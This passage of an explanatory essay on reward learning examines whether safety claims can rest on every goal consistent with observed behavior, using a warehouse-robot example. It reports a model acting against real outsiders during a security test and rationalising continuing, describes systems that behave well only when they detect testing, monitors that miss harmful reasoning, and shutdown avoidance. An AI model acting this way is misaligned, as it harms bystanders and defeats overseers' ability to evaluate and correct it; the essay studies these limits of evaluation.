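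The choice that minimax regret favors can also depend on the units of reward. In the offer of 10 parcels with a broken vase or 8 without, the largest regret, measured in parcels, is 2 for breaking the vase and 1 for sparing it, so minimax regret favors sparing it. Dividing all rewards by λ measures them in vases instead. The regret of breaking the vase becomes 1 − 2/λ, which is at most 0.5, and the regret of sparing it becomes 2/λ − 1, which is at most 1, so minimax regret favors breaking it. The rule compares a loss under one goal with a loss under another, and the robot's choices don't determine how to make that comparison. An owner who cares about money can settle it by deciding that a parcel is worth the same number of dollars whatever λ is.

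Regret is also a good guide to what the owner should find out next. For the second machine, the owner only needs to know whether λ is above 3, and one well-chosen question is enough. Regan and Boutilier tested this idea on 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each. Their program asked yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this reward at least *b*?", concentrating on rewards that affected the best policy or its strongest alternative. On average, it found a policy with no remaining regret after fewer than 100 questions, when the ranges of the rewards still had 68% of their original total length. Always halving the widest range cut the total length to 16% but removed the regret more slowly. In a larger test, which involved dividing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after the program had asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards.

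Both tests assume that somebody can answer the questions truthfully. Exact minimax regret also takes so much computation that it was practical only for small environments, although an approximation did nearly as well.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend hedging to other uses of a reward. They define a loss for each use, then choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. For planning, this is minimax regret. For estimating λ itself, it gives the midpoint, 2.5, which is off by at most 1.5.

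They call the worst-case loss that remains the uninformativeness of the data for that use. It is 1 parcel for the second machine, or 2/3 of a parcel if the machine may choose at random. If the owner can't accept that loss, they have to collect more data or settle for a weaker guarantee. This improves on the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the set, which gives no idea of how large the loss could be.

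If the aim is to output a single reward, the safest choice, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error, may lie outside the feasible set. If the evidence left only λ = 1 and λ = 4, for example, the safest choice would be λ = 2.5, which the evidence has ruled out. Acting on λ = 2.5 could be sensible, but that value would be a false description of the robot.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that a policy based on one prior depends, even with unlimited data, on the part of that prior that data can't revise. It considers instead every prior on the identified set and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable one. With unlimited data, the least favorable prior can put all its probability on the single worst value, so this is the same as hedging over the set. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), a decision maker likewise keeps several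 distributions within each identified set, because the data don't settle the quantity that determines the payoff.

### One average reward to represent the set

Many algorithms need a single reward to plan with. To avoid a constant reward, Kim and colleagues use an idea related to Lazzati and Metelli's reward centroid, the average of a bounded part of the feasible set.

The best policy for the centroid, the average of the rewards in the set, has the smallest average regret. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the set equals its value under the average reward. For the second machine, a flat prior on λ gives an average λ of 2.5. Breaking the vase is then worth 7.5 on average and sparing it is worth 7, so the machine breaks it.

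The average depends on which part of the unbounded set we include. To avoid favoring some policies in advance, as a flat average over a fixed box does, Lazzati and Metelli limit the state values V and the penalties ζ instead, adjusted so that every policy that always takes the same action in each state gets an equal volume of rewards. The average then has a simple form. The state values are as often positive as negative, so they average to zero. The penalties average to the same number for every action the agent avoided. After rescaling, the centroid is

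- 1 for each action the agent took in a state it visited;
- 0 for every other action in those states;
- 1/*A* for each action in a state it never visited, where *A* is the number of actions.

For the two-state agent that moves from A to B and stays there, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to moving from A and to staying in B, and 0 to the other two actions. This is Reward 2 from the earlier table with 1 added to every entry. Observers can compute the centroid from recordings alone, and the result is exact once the recordings include every state the agent visits. If they assumed the right choice rule and the environment stays the same, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the agent's true reward.

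The centroid doesn't show that the rewards it averages disagree. It penalizes leaving B and staying in A equally, though the agent's behavior doesn't show that they are equally bad. The centroid gives the same incentives as Reward 2, so a machine that plans with it stays in A after the engineer swaps the buttons there, whereas an agent with Reward 1 would go to B.

Noisy behavior doesn't fix this. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the centroid assigns each action the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the most likely action in the same state. If the agent has Reward 1 and β = 1, this gives −0.9 for staying in A, −1.9 for leaving B, and 0 for the other two actions. These values are Reward 1 after potential shaping, and an agent maximizing them also stays in A after the swap. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, whom Lazzati and Metelli cite, had already warned that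 a similar reward can fail in new environments.

Lazzati and Metelli's experiments show the same tendency. In one, a demonstrator on a 10-by-10 grid moved right for a few steps and then stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the arrow controls, so that the command for right moved the agent left. The policy from the centroid repeated the demonstrated commands wherever it could, much like a policy built purely to imitate them. Whether that is the right generalization depends on whether the demonstrator cared about the commands or the destination, which the recordings didn't show.

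The prior is also guaranteed to treat policies equally only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. In a new environment, it may favor some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli use the prior only to choose a policy when no other information is available, and they don't assume that the agent's reward came from it.

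## Can a safety claim rest on every remaining goal?

The warehouse robot will spare a vase when breaking it would gain only half a parcel, because every penalty that fits its behavior gives that answer. An AI developer could try to show that a system is safe in the same way, without ever learning its goal. The argument would have three premises:

1. The system's conduct comes from some goal through a known choice rule.
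2. The true goal is on the developer's list of candidates.
3. Every candidate that fits the evidence leads to acceptable conduct wherever people will use the system.

It follows that the system will behave acceptably wherever people use it. The true goal produced the evidence, so it fits the evidence, and if it is on the list of candidates, anything true of every fitting candidate is true of it. It is difficult to make all three premises true at once.

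### Objections to each premise

A system may not have a single goal. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had acted against real people unconnected to the cybersecurity test it was taking. The model did no harm in the end, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add more and more signs that its target was a real outsider. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person, but it continued in every run, even after 16 edits. An observer who inferred its goal from its answers would therefore reach a different conclusion from one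 who inferred it from its actions.

The developer can reply by listing complete accounts of the system instead of goals alone. Each account has a goal, a set of beliefs and a rule for acting on them, and a single account can cover a system that pursues different goals in different settings. This makes the premise about goals and choice rules easy to accept, but it makes the list much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every goal fits the observed behavior if the rule can be anything.

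Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people were simulated characters. If it believed this, a goal of finishing the task without hurting anybody would explain its conduct as well as a goal of finishing the task whatever the harm. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. The later experiments count against the harmless explanation. The model's reasons for treating people as simulated were often invalid and always favored carrying on. It also continued in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added a section to its notes telling it to stop.

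The premise that the list contains the true goal is harder to check, because the data may not show when it is false, as with the second warehouse robot. The remedy is to add candidates, which is safe for the same reason that using an outer set is.

To rest a safety claim on every remaining goal, the developer has to say where people will use the system and for what. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can't rule out any decision if nobody specifies how a new environment will differ. The developer also has to find the worst goal that fits the observed behavior. Checking a thousand candidates at random could easily miss it, and an exact search is practical only for small problems.

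### The dilemma over the list

Suppose a camera in the warehouse has a red light that was on during both Monday and Tuesday. One candidate goal that fits everything the robot did has a penalty of 3 parcels per vase when the light is on and no penalty when it is off. A robot with this goal would smash a vase to gain half a parcel as soon as the light went off.

If the developer's list includes this goal, the prediction that the robot won't break vases for trivial gains no longer holds on days without the light. If the list leaves it out, the prediction holds, but the developer needs a reason for the omission, and observing more days with the light on would not provide one.

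A list of candidate goals is rich if, for every goal on it that fits the evidence, it also has a goal that leads to the same behavior in every tested situation but unacceptable behavior in some untested one. With a rich list, no test result can support the safety claim. A list that lets the claim succeed must therefore connect behavior in untested situations to behavior in tested ones. We have to assume that connection, just as we assumed that reward depends only on the state when we predicted the two-state agent's move after the engineer swapped its buttons.

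Some lists fall between these extremes. Suppose the penalty can differ by at most *d* parcels between days with the light and days without it. On a day without the light, the penalty is between 1 − *d* and 4 + *d*. The robot will still spare a vase for half a parcel if *d* is below 0.5, and still break one for 5 parcels if *d* is below 1. The developer now has to find out how large *d* could be, which may be easier than defending the claim that it is zero.

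### Systems that respond to signs of being tested

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a formal version of the dilemma. A candidate here is any full account of how a system acts, given the interaction so far and a signal that is correlated with testing, such as the format of the prompts. Candidates don't need to have goals, so the result also applies to a system without one. The theorem has three assumptions:

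- The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of interactions.
- The candidates include systems whose conduct can depend on the signal.
- Two candidates act alike in every tested interaction and differently somewhere else.

If two candidate goals give the system's steps the same probabilities in a set of interactions, no test confined to those interactions can distinguish them, however often the evaluator repeats it. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The evaluator's steps also have the same probabilities under both candidates, so every possible record is equally likely under both.

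If two such candidates exist, the conclusion follows whether or not there is a signal. The signal matters because it defeats an obvious remedy, which is to test the system on the tasks it will face in use. Such tests can fail since the system can handle the same task differently depending on whether the signal is present.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. The first always takes a safe path. The second takes shortcuts wherever guardrails are sparse, but every test layout had guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

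The paper also gives a limit on how far conduct can change between tests and real use:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest possible difference between the probability of a behavior in tests and its probability in real use. *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and whether it is being tested, with tests and real use equally likely beforehand. Suppose the system's only clue is a sign that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real cases. Then *I* is about 0.02 and *V* is at most 0.2, so a system that never misbehaves in tests would misbehave in at most a fifth of real cases.

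This result is useful because an evaluator can make progress by removing clues. But guaranteeing that misconduct happens in at most one real case in a thousand requires the sign's frequency in tests and in use to differ by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The tasks themselves count as clues, so they have to match too. An evaluator can also measure only the clues it has thought of, and the system may pick up on others.

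Tests still find failures, and passing them is necessary evidence of alignment. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that tests are useless or that a well-behaved system must be deceptive.

### Newer models that misbehave less

The AISI investigation is a real case of this problem. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a stated target, and recorded how often a model attempted the most serious kind of action against an outsider. The table also gives the most common reason in a model's reasoning when it stopped short of such an action.

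| Model | Runs with the most serious action | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
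| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but the goals that fit their behavior may differ. If obstacles stopped GPT-5.5 from misbehaving, it could misbehave in a setting with fewer of them.

Anthropic's newer models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5, and they also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. At least three accounts fit these facts:

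- Training taught the newer models to respect the limits of a task everywhere.
- The newer models respect the limits when they suspect a test and would otherwise act much as Mythos 5 did.
- The newer models accept the limits but often overlook them, and suspecting a test reminds them.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers favored a benign reading like the last one for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The accounts lead to different predictions about ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test.

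Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment rather than to awareness of the test. Anthropic has emphasized training, saying of a similar incident in its own tests that many of the behaviors had changed considerably as its training evolved, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two organizations as disagreeing on this point. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 repeated its misconduct in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Such figures measure how much models differ in replays but don't identify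 the cause.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem because in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks an exercise is fictional may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the 32% may overstate how often it would misbehave in real use.

### Shortening the list on independent grounds

The developer could remove awkward candidate goals if something other than the tests ruled them out. The usual argument is that simplicity does, because training is unlikely to produce one way of behaving for tests and another for real use. Santos-Grueiro responds by demonstrating that a current language model can learn to behave this way. That is enough to keep these goals on the list, but it doesn't show how often training would produce this behavior when no one is trying to.

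Stronger assumptions can support stronger safety claims. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "driver's test" for robots. It assumes that the robot always takes a best action for some reward function, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses. A robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal for its reward is also optimal for the tester's. The definition covers every optimal policy because otherwise a robot with zero reward, for which all policies are optimal, would count as aligned.

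Suppose the warehouse owner thinks a broken vase is as bad as losing 2 parcels. The owner then wants the robot to take the wide aisle on Monday and the narrow one on Tuesday. A robot with parcel weight *p* and vase weight *v* is certain to make those choices if *p* < *v* < 4*p*. These inequalities describe the feasible set without its ties, which are the zero reward and the end points λ = 1 and λ = 4. If the robot will only ever face those two choices, the owner can certify it without knowing its λ, because every remaining goal apart from the ties leads to the choices the owner wants.

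The same inequalities work for any robot, so the owner can prepare one test in advance. The robot can take the test by reporting its weights, by reporting its reward in a few states (at most as many as there are features), or by comparing pairs of recorded runs. On a small grid with an island, two comparisons are enough to verify any robot. One checks that it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than in water.

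Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, because the robot might do something else the next time. Brown and colleagues tried tests of this kind that were usually accurate but could pass a bad robot. They also built tests for a driving simulator from preferences between recorded drives, given by either people or programs. The best tests based on a program's preferences made no errors, and one of them had only six questions. In a pilot study with people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time.

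They also prove that two tests are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, if the tester can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in it. Checking takes fewer tests than learning because the tester already knows the right answer. To learn λ, an observer has to keep halving the range. To check that λ is within 0.1 of 2, the owner needs only two offers, since the robot should spare a vase for 1.9 parcels and break one for 2.1.

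These proofs assume that the robot maximizes one reward. Safety evaluators worry about a robot that acts one way in tests and another way in real use, and such a robot breaks this assumption unless its state includes whether a test is under way. If the state does include this, the tester has to put the robot in a state that it treats as real use. The robot's reports about its weights and preferences also have to be honest.

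Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a similar one. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a shutdown state it can't leave in at most *N* steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches shutdown in at most *N* + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar if every state in one has a counterpart in the other with a similar reward and similar prospects.

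The proof requires the shutdown state to differ clearly from every other state. Suppose somebody replaces the robot's off switch with one that puts it in standby, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of waking at each step. This is a tiny change by the theorem's measure, but the robot never truly shuts down. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". In their version, no policy can reach the true shutdown state after the change, so the example illustrates faulty equipment more than an agent that wants to stay on.

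The theorem also assumes that the agent's reward is known. A developer with a list of candidate rewards could apply it to each one, but the size of the permitted change depends on the candidate. The smallest permitted change is still above zero if the list is finite, but the permitted changes could get arbitrarily close to zero if it is infinite.

Gunter and colleagues prove another theorem that doesn't need a reward. It covers any fixed policy whose outputs vary smoothly with its inputs, such as a language model that is no longer in training. Let ρ be the largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities among the states from which the system can still reach shutdown. (This is roughly the chance that it is still running after one more step.) For small enough changes in the environment, the probability of eventually shutting down falls, per unit of change, by less than

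1/(1 − ρ) × (1 + 1/(1 − ρ)) × (number of shutdown states)

With one shutdown state and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 6. With ρ = 0.99, which describes a system that runs for about 100 steps, it is 10,100. At that value, a guarantee that the probability falls by less than one percentage point covers only changes smaller than about a millionth. A realistic change would probably be far larger, because its size is the sum of the changes in every transition probability.

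Gunter and colleagues accept that their bounds may be too weak to use. They also point out that more capable models will better distinguish test inputs from real ones, which increases the distance between the two environments and weakens the guarantee. Developers can at least measure this distance. Even a system that meets the guarantee might resist shutdown for a while before accepting it.

### More situations, evidence from inside, and smaller claims

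Testing an agent in a new kind of situation can rule out candidate goals that more of the same tests would leave. One day with the camera light off could show whether the robot's penalty depends on the light. In practice, the agent's behavior may depend on a sign that nobody has thought of. In a separate study, UK AISI found that every model it tested could, when prompted, reliably tell its test scenarios from real deployment data. Anthropic now bases some tests on records of its own internal use to make them more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company considers this helpful but not enough.

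Some situations are also hard to stage in tests. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models, but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Observing a system in real use avoids staging, but a long record of good conduct would still fit a candidate goal that makes the system wait for a rare opportunity, and people would already depend on the system by the time that record existed.

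Evidence from inside the system can separate candidates that act alike. Santos-Grueiro notes that an evaluator could tell two candidates apart by recording their internal states, if those states differ systematically, but does not claim that current tools are good enough to do this. Reasoning text already helps, and Järviniemi and colleagues needed it to show that GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually stopped for different reasons.

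They warn that this text comes from the model under investigation and that they have no clear way to verify it. It can also leave out what matters. In replays of the July incident, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model took the harmful action, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A monitor that accepted Mythos 5's invalid reasons for treating people as simulated would not have flagged a problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Evidence from a model's internal states also requires an assumption about which states correspond to which goals, just as evidence from behavior requires a choice rule.

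The developer can also claim less, replacing "the system will behave acceptably everywhere" with "the system will behave acceptably in these settings, provided that it treats them as it treated our tests". Stating the condition lets readers dispute it. Santos-Grueiro recommends reading test results in a similar way, as evidence that the system belongs to a class of candidates that comply under the test conditions. Ruling out a few dangerous decisions under a specified change, as Bellot and colleagues do, may also be enough if other safeguards cover the rest. UK AISI argues similarly about its own tests that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Claiming less seems the most workable reply, because it doesn't require anybody to settle what the system wants.

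### One dangerous goal is enough to refute the claim

We can also use the candidates to challenge a safety claim, which avoids much of this difficulty. If one dangerous goal fits all the evidence and stated assumptions, the evidence doesn't support the claim. One example is enough, so there is no need for a complete list or a search for the worst candidate. The example must actually fit, so it has to come from an inner set, not just an outer one.

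Krakovna and Kramar's goals that avoid shutdown can serve as examples of dangerous goals that fit the observed behavior. So can the goal of a warehouse robot with a switch-off weight of σ = 1,000, since that robot would have done the same things on Monday and Tuesday. Neither example shows that a system actually has a dangerous goal.

A critic could say that it is too easy to object to a safety claim this way, because some goal that turns dangerous next year will fit any record of good conduct. Such a goal does always exist, and an objection that applies equally to every system gives no reason to trust one less than another. But the developer can answer by stating and defending an assumption that excludes the goal. This is easy if the assumption is that a robot's preferences don't depend on the year, and much harder if it is that a model ignores signs of being tested when its reasoning often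 mentions them.

Observed misconduct is stronger evidence than a hypothetical goal, because it rules out every candidate goal that would never have led to that behavior in that situation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model suspected it was in a simulation, partly because some models also state such suspicions in real use.

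### A set-valued report on the warehouse robot

A report on the robot could begin with its assumptions:

1. The robot's reward for a day is the number of parcels it delivers, minus λ for each vase it breaks, minus σ each time somebody switches it off.
2. It always takes an option with the highest reward.
3. It knows what each option will lead to.
4. λ and σ are the same whether or not anybody is watching.

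**Evidence.** On Monday, the robot chose 9 parcels and no breakage over 10 parcels and one broken vase. On Tuesday, it chose 10 parcels and one broken vase over 6 parcels and no breakage. Neither choice affected its chance of being shut down.

**Identified set.** λ is between 1 and 4, and σ can be any number. The set is sharp.

The robust conclusions in the table apply to choices that don't affect the chance of a shutdown. Each breakdown point is how far one assumption can fail before a conclusion no longer holds, provided the other assumptions hold exactly.

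| Conclusion | Reward lost to mistakes, per day (ε) | Change in λ when nobody is watching (*d*) | Unlisted cost of Tuesday's detour (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a vase to deliver 5 more parcels | Below 0.5 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Spares a vase when breaking it would gain half a parcel | Below 0.25 | Below 0.5 | Any |
| Prefers not to break vases, other things equal | Below 1 | Below 1 | Any |

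If several assumptions fail together, the prediction about 5 parcels holds as long as *b* + 2ε + *d* is below 1, and the prediction about half a parcel holds as long as 2ε + *d* is below 0.5.

If breaking a vase makes a shutdown more likely, the prediction about 5 parcels needs a limit on σ. If σ is at most 50, the prediction holds as long as the extra chance of a shutdown is below 2%.

**Open questions.**

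- Would the robot break a vase for 2 parcels? Offering it this choice once would settle the question.
- Does λ change when nobody is watching? The evidence sets no limit on *d*. To find one, the owner would have to record the robot's choices on days that it can't distinguish from unwatched ones.
- Would the robot give up 2 parcels to avoid being switched off? The evidence sets no limit on σ, so the owner should not yet tell the staff that the robot will accept a shutdown. If the robot accepts one at the end of the day, when no deliveries are at stake, and could have avoided it by giving up 1 parcel, then σ is at most 1.
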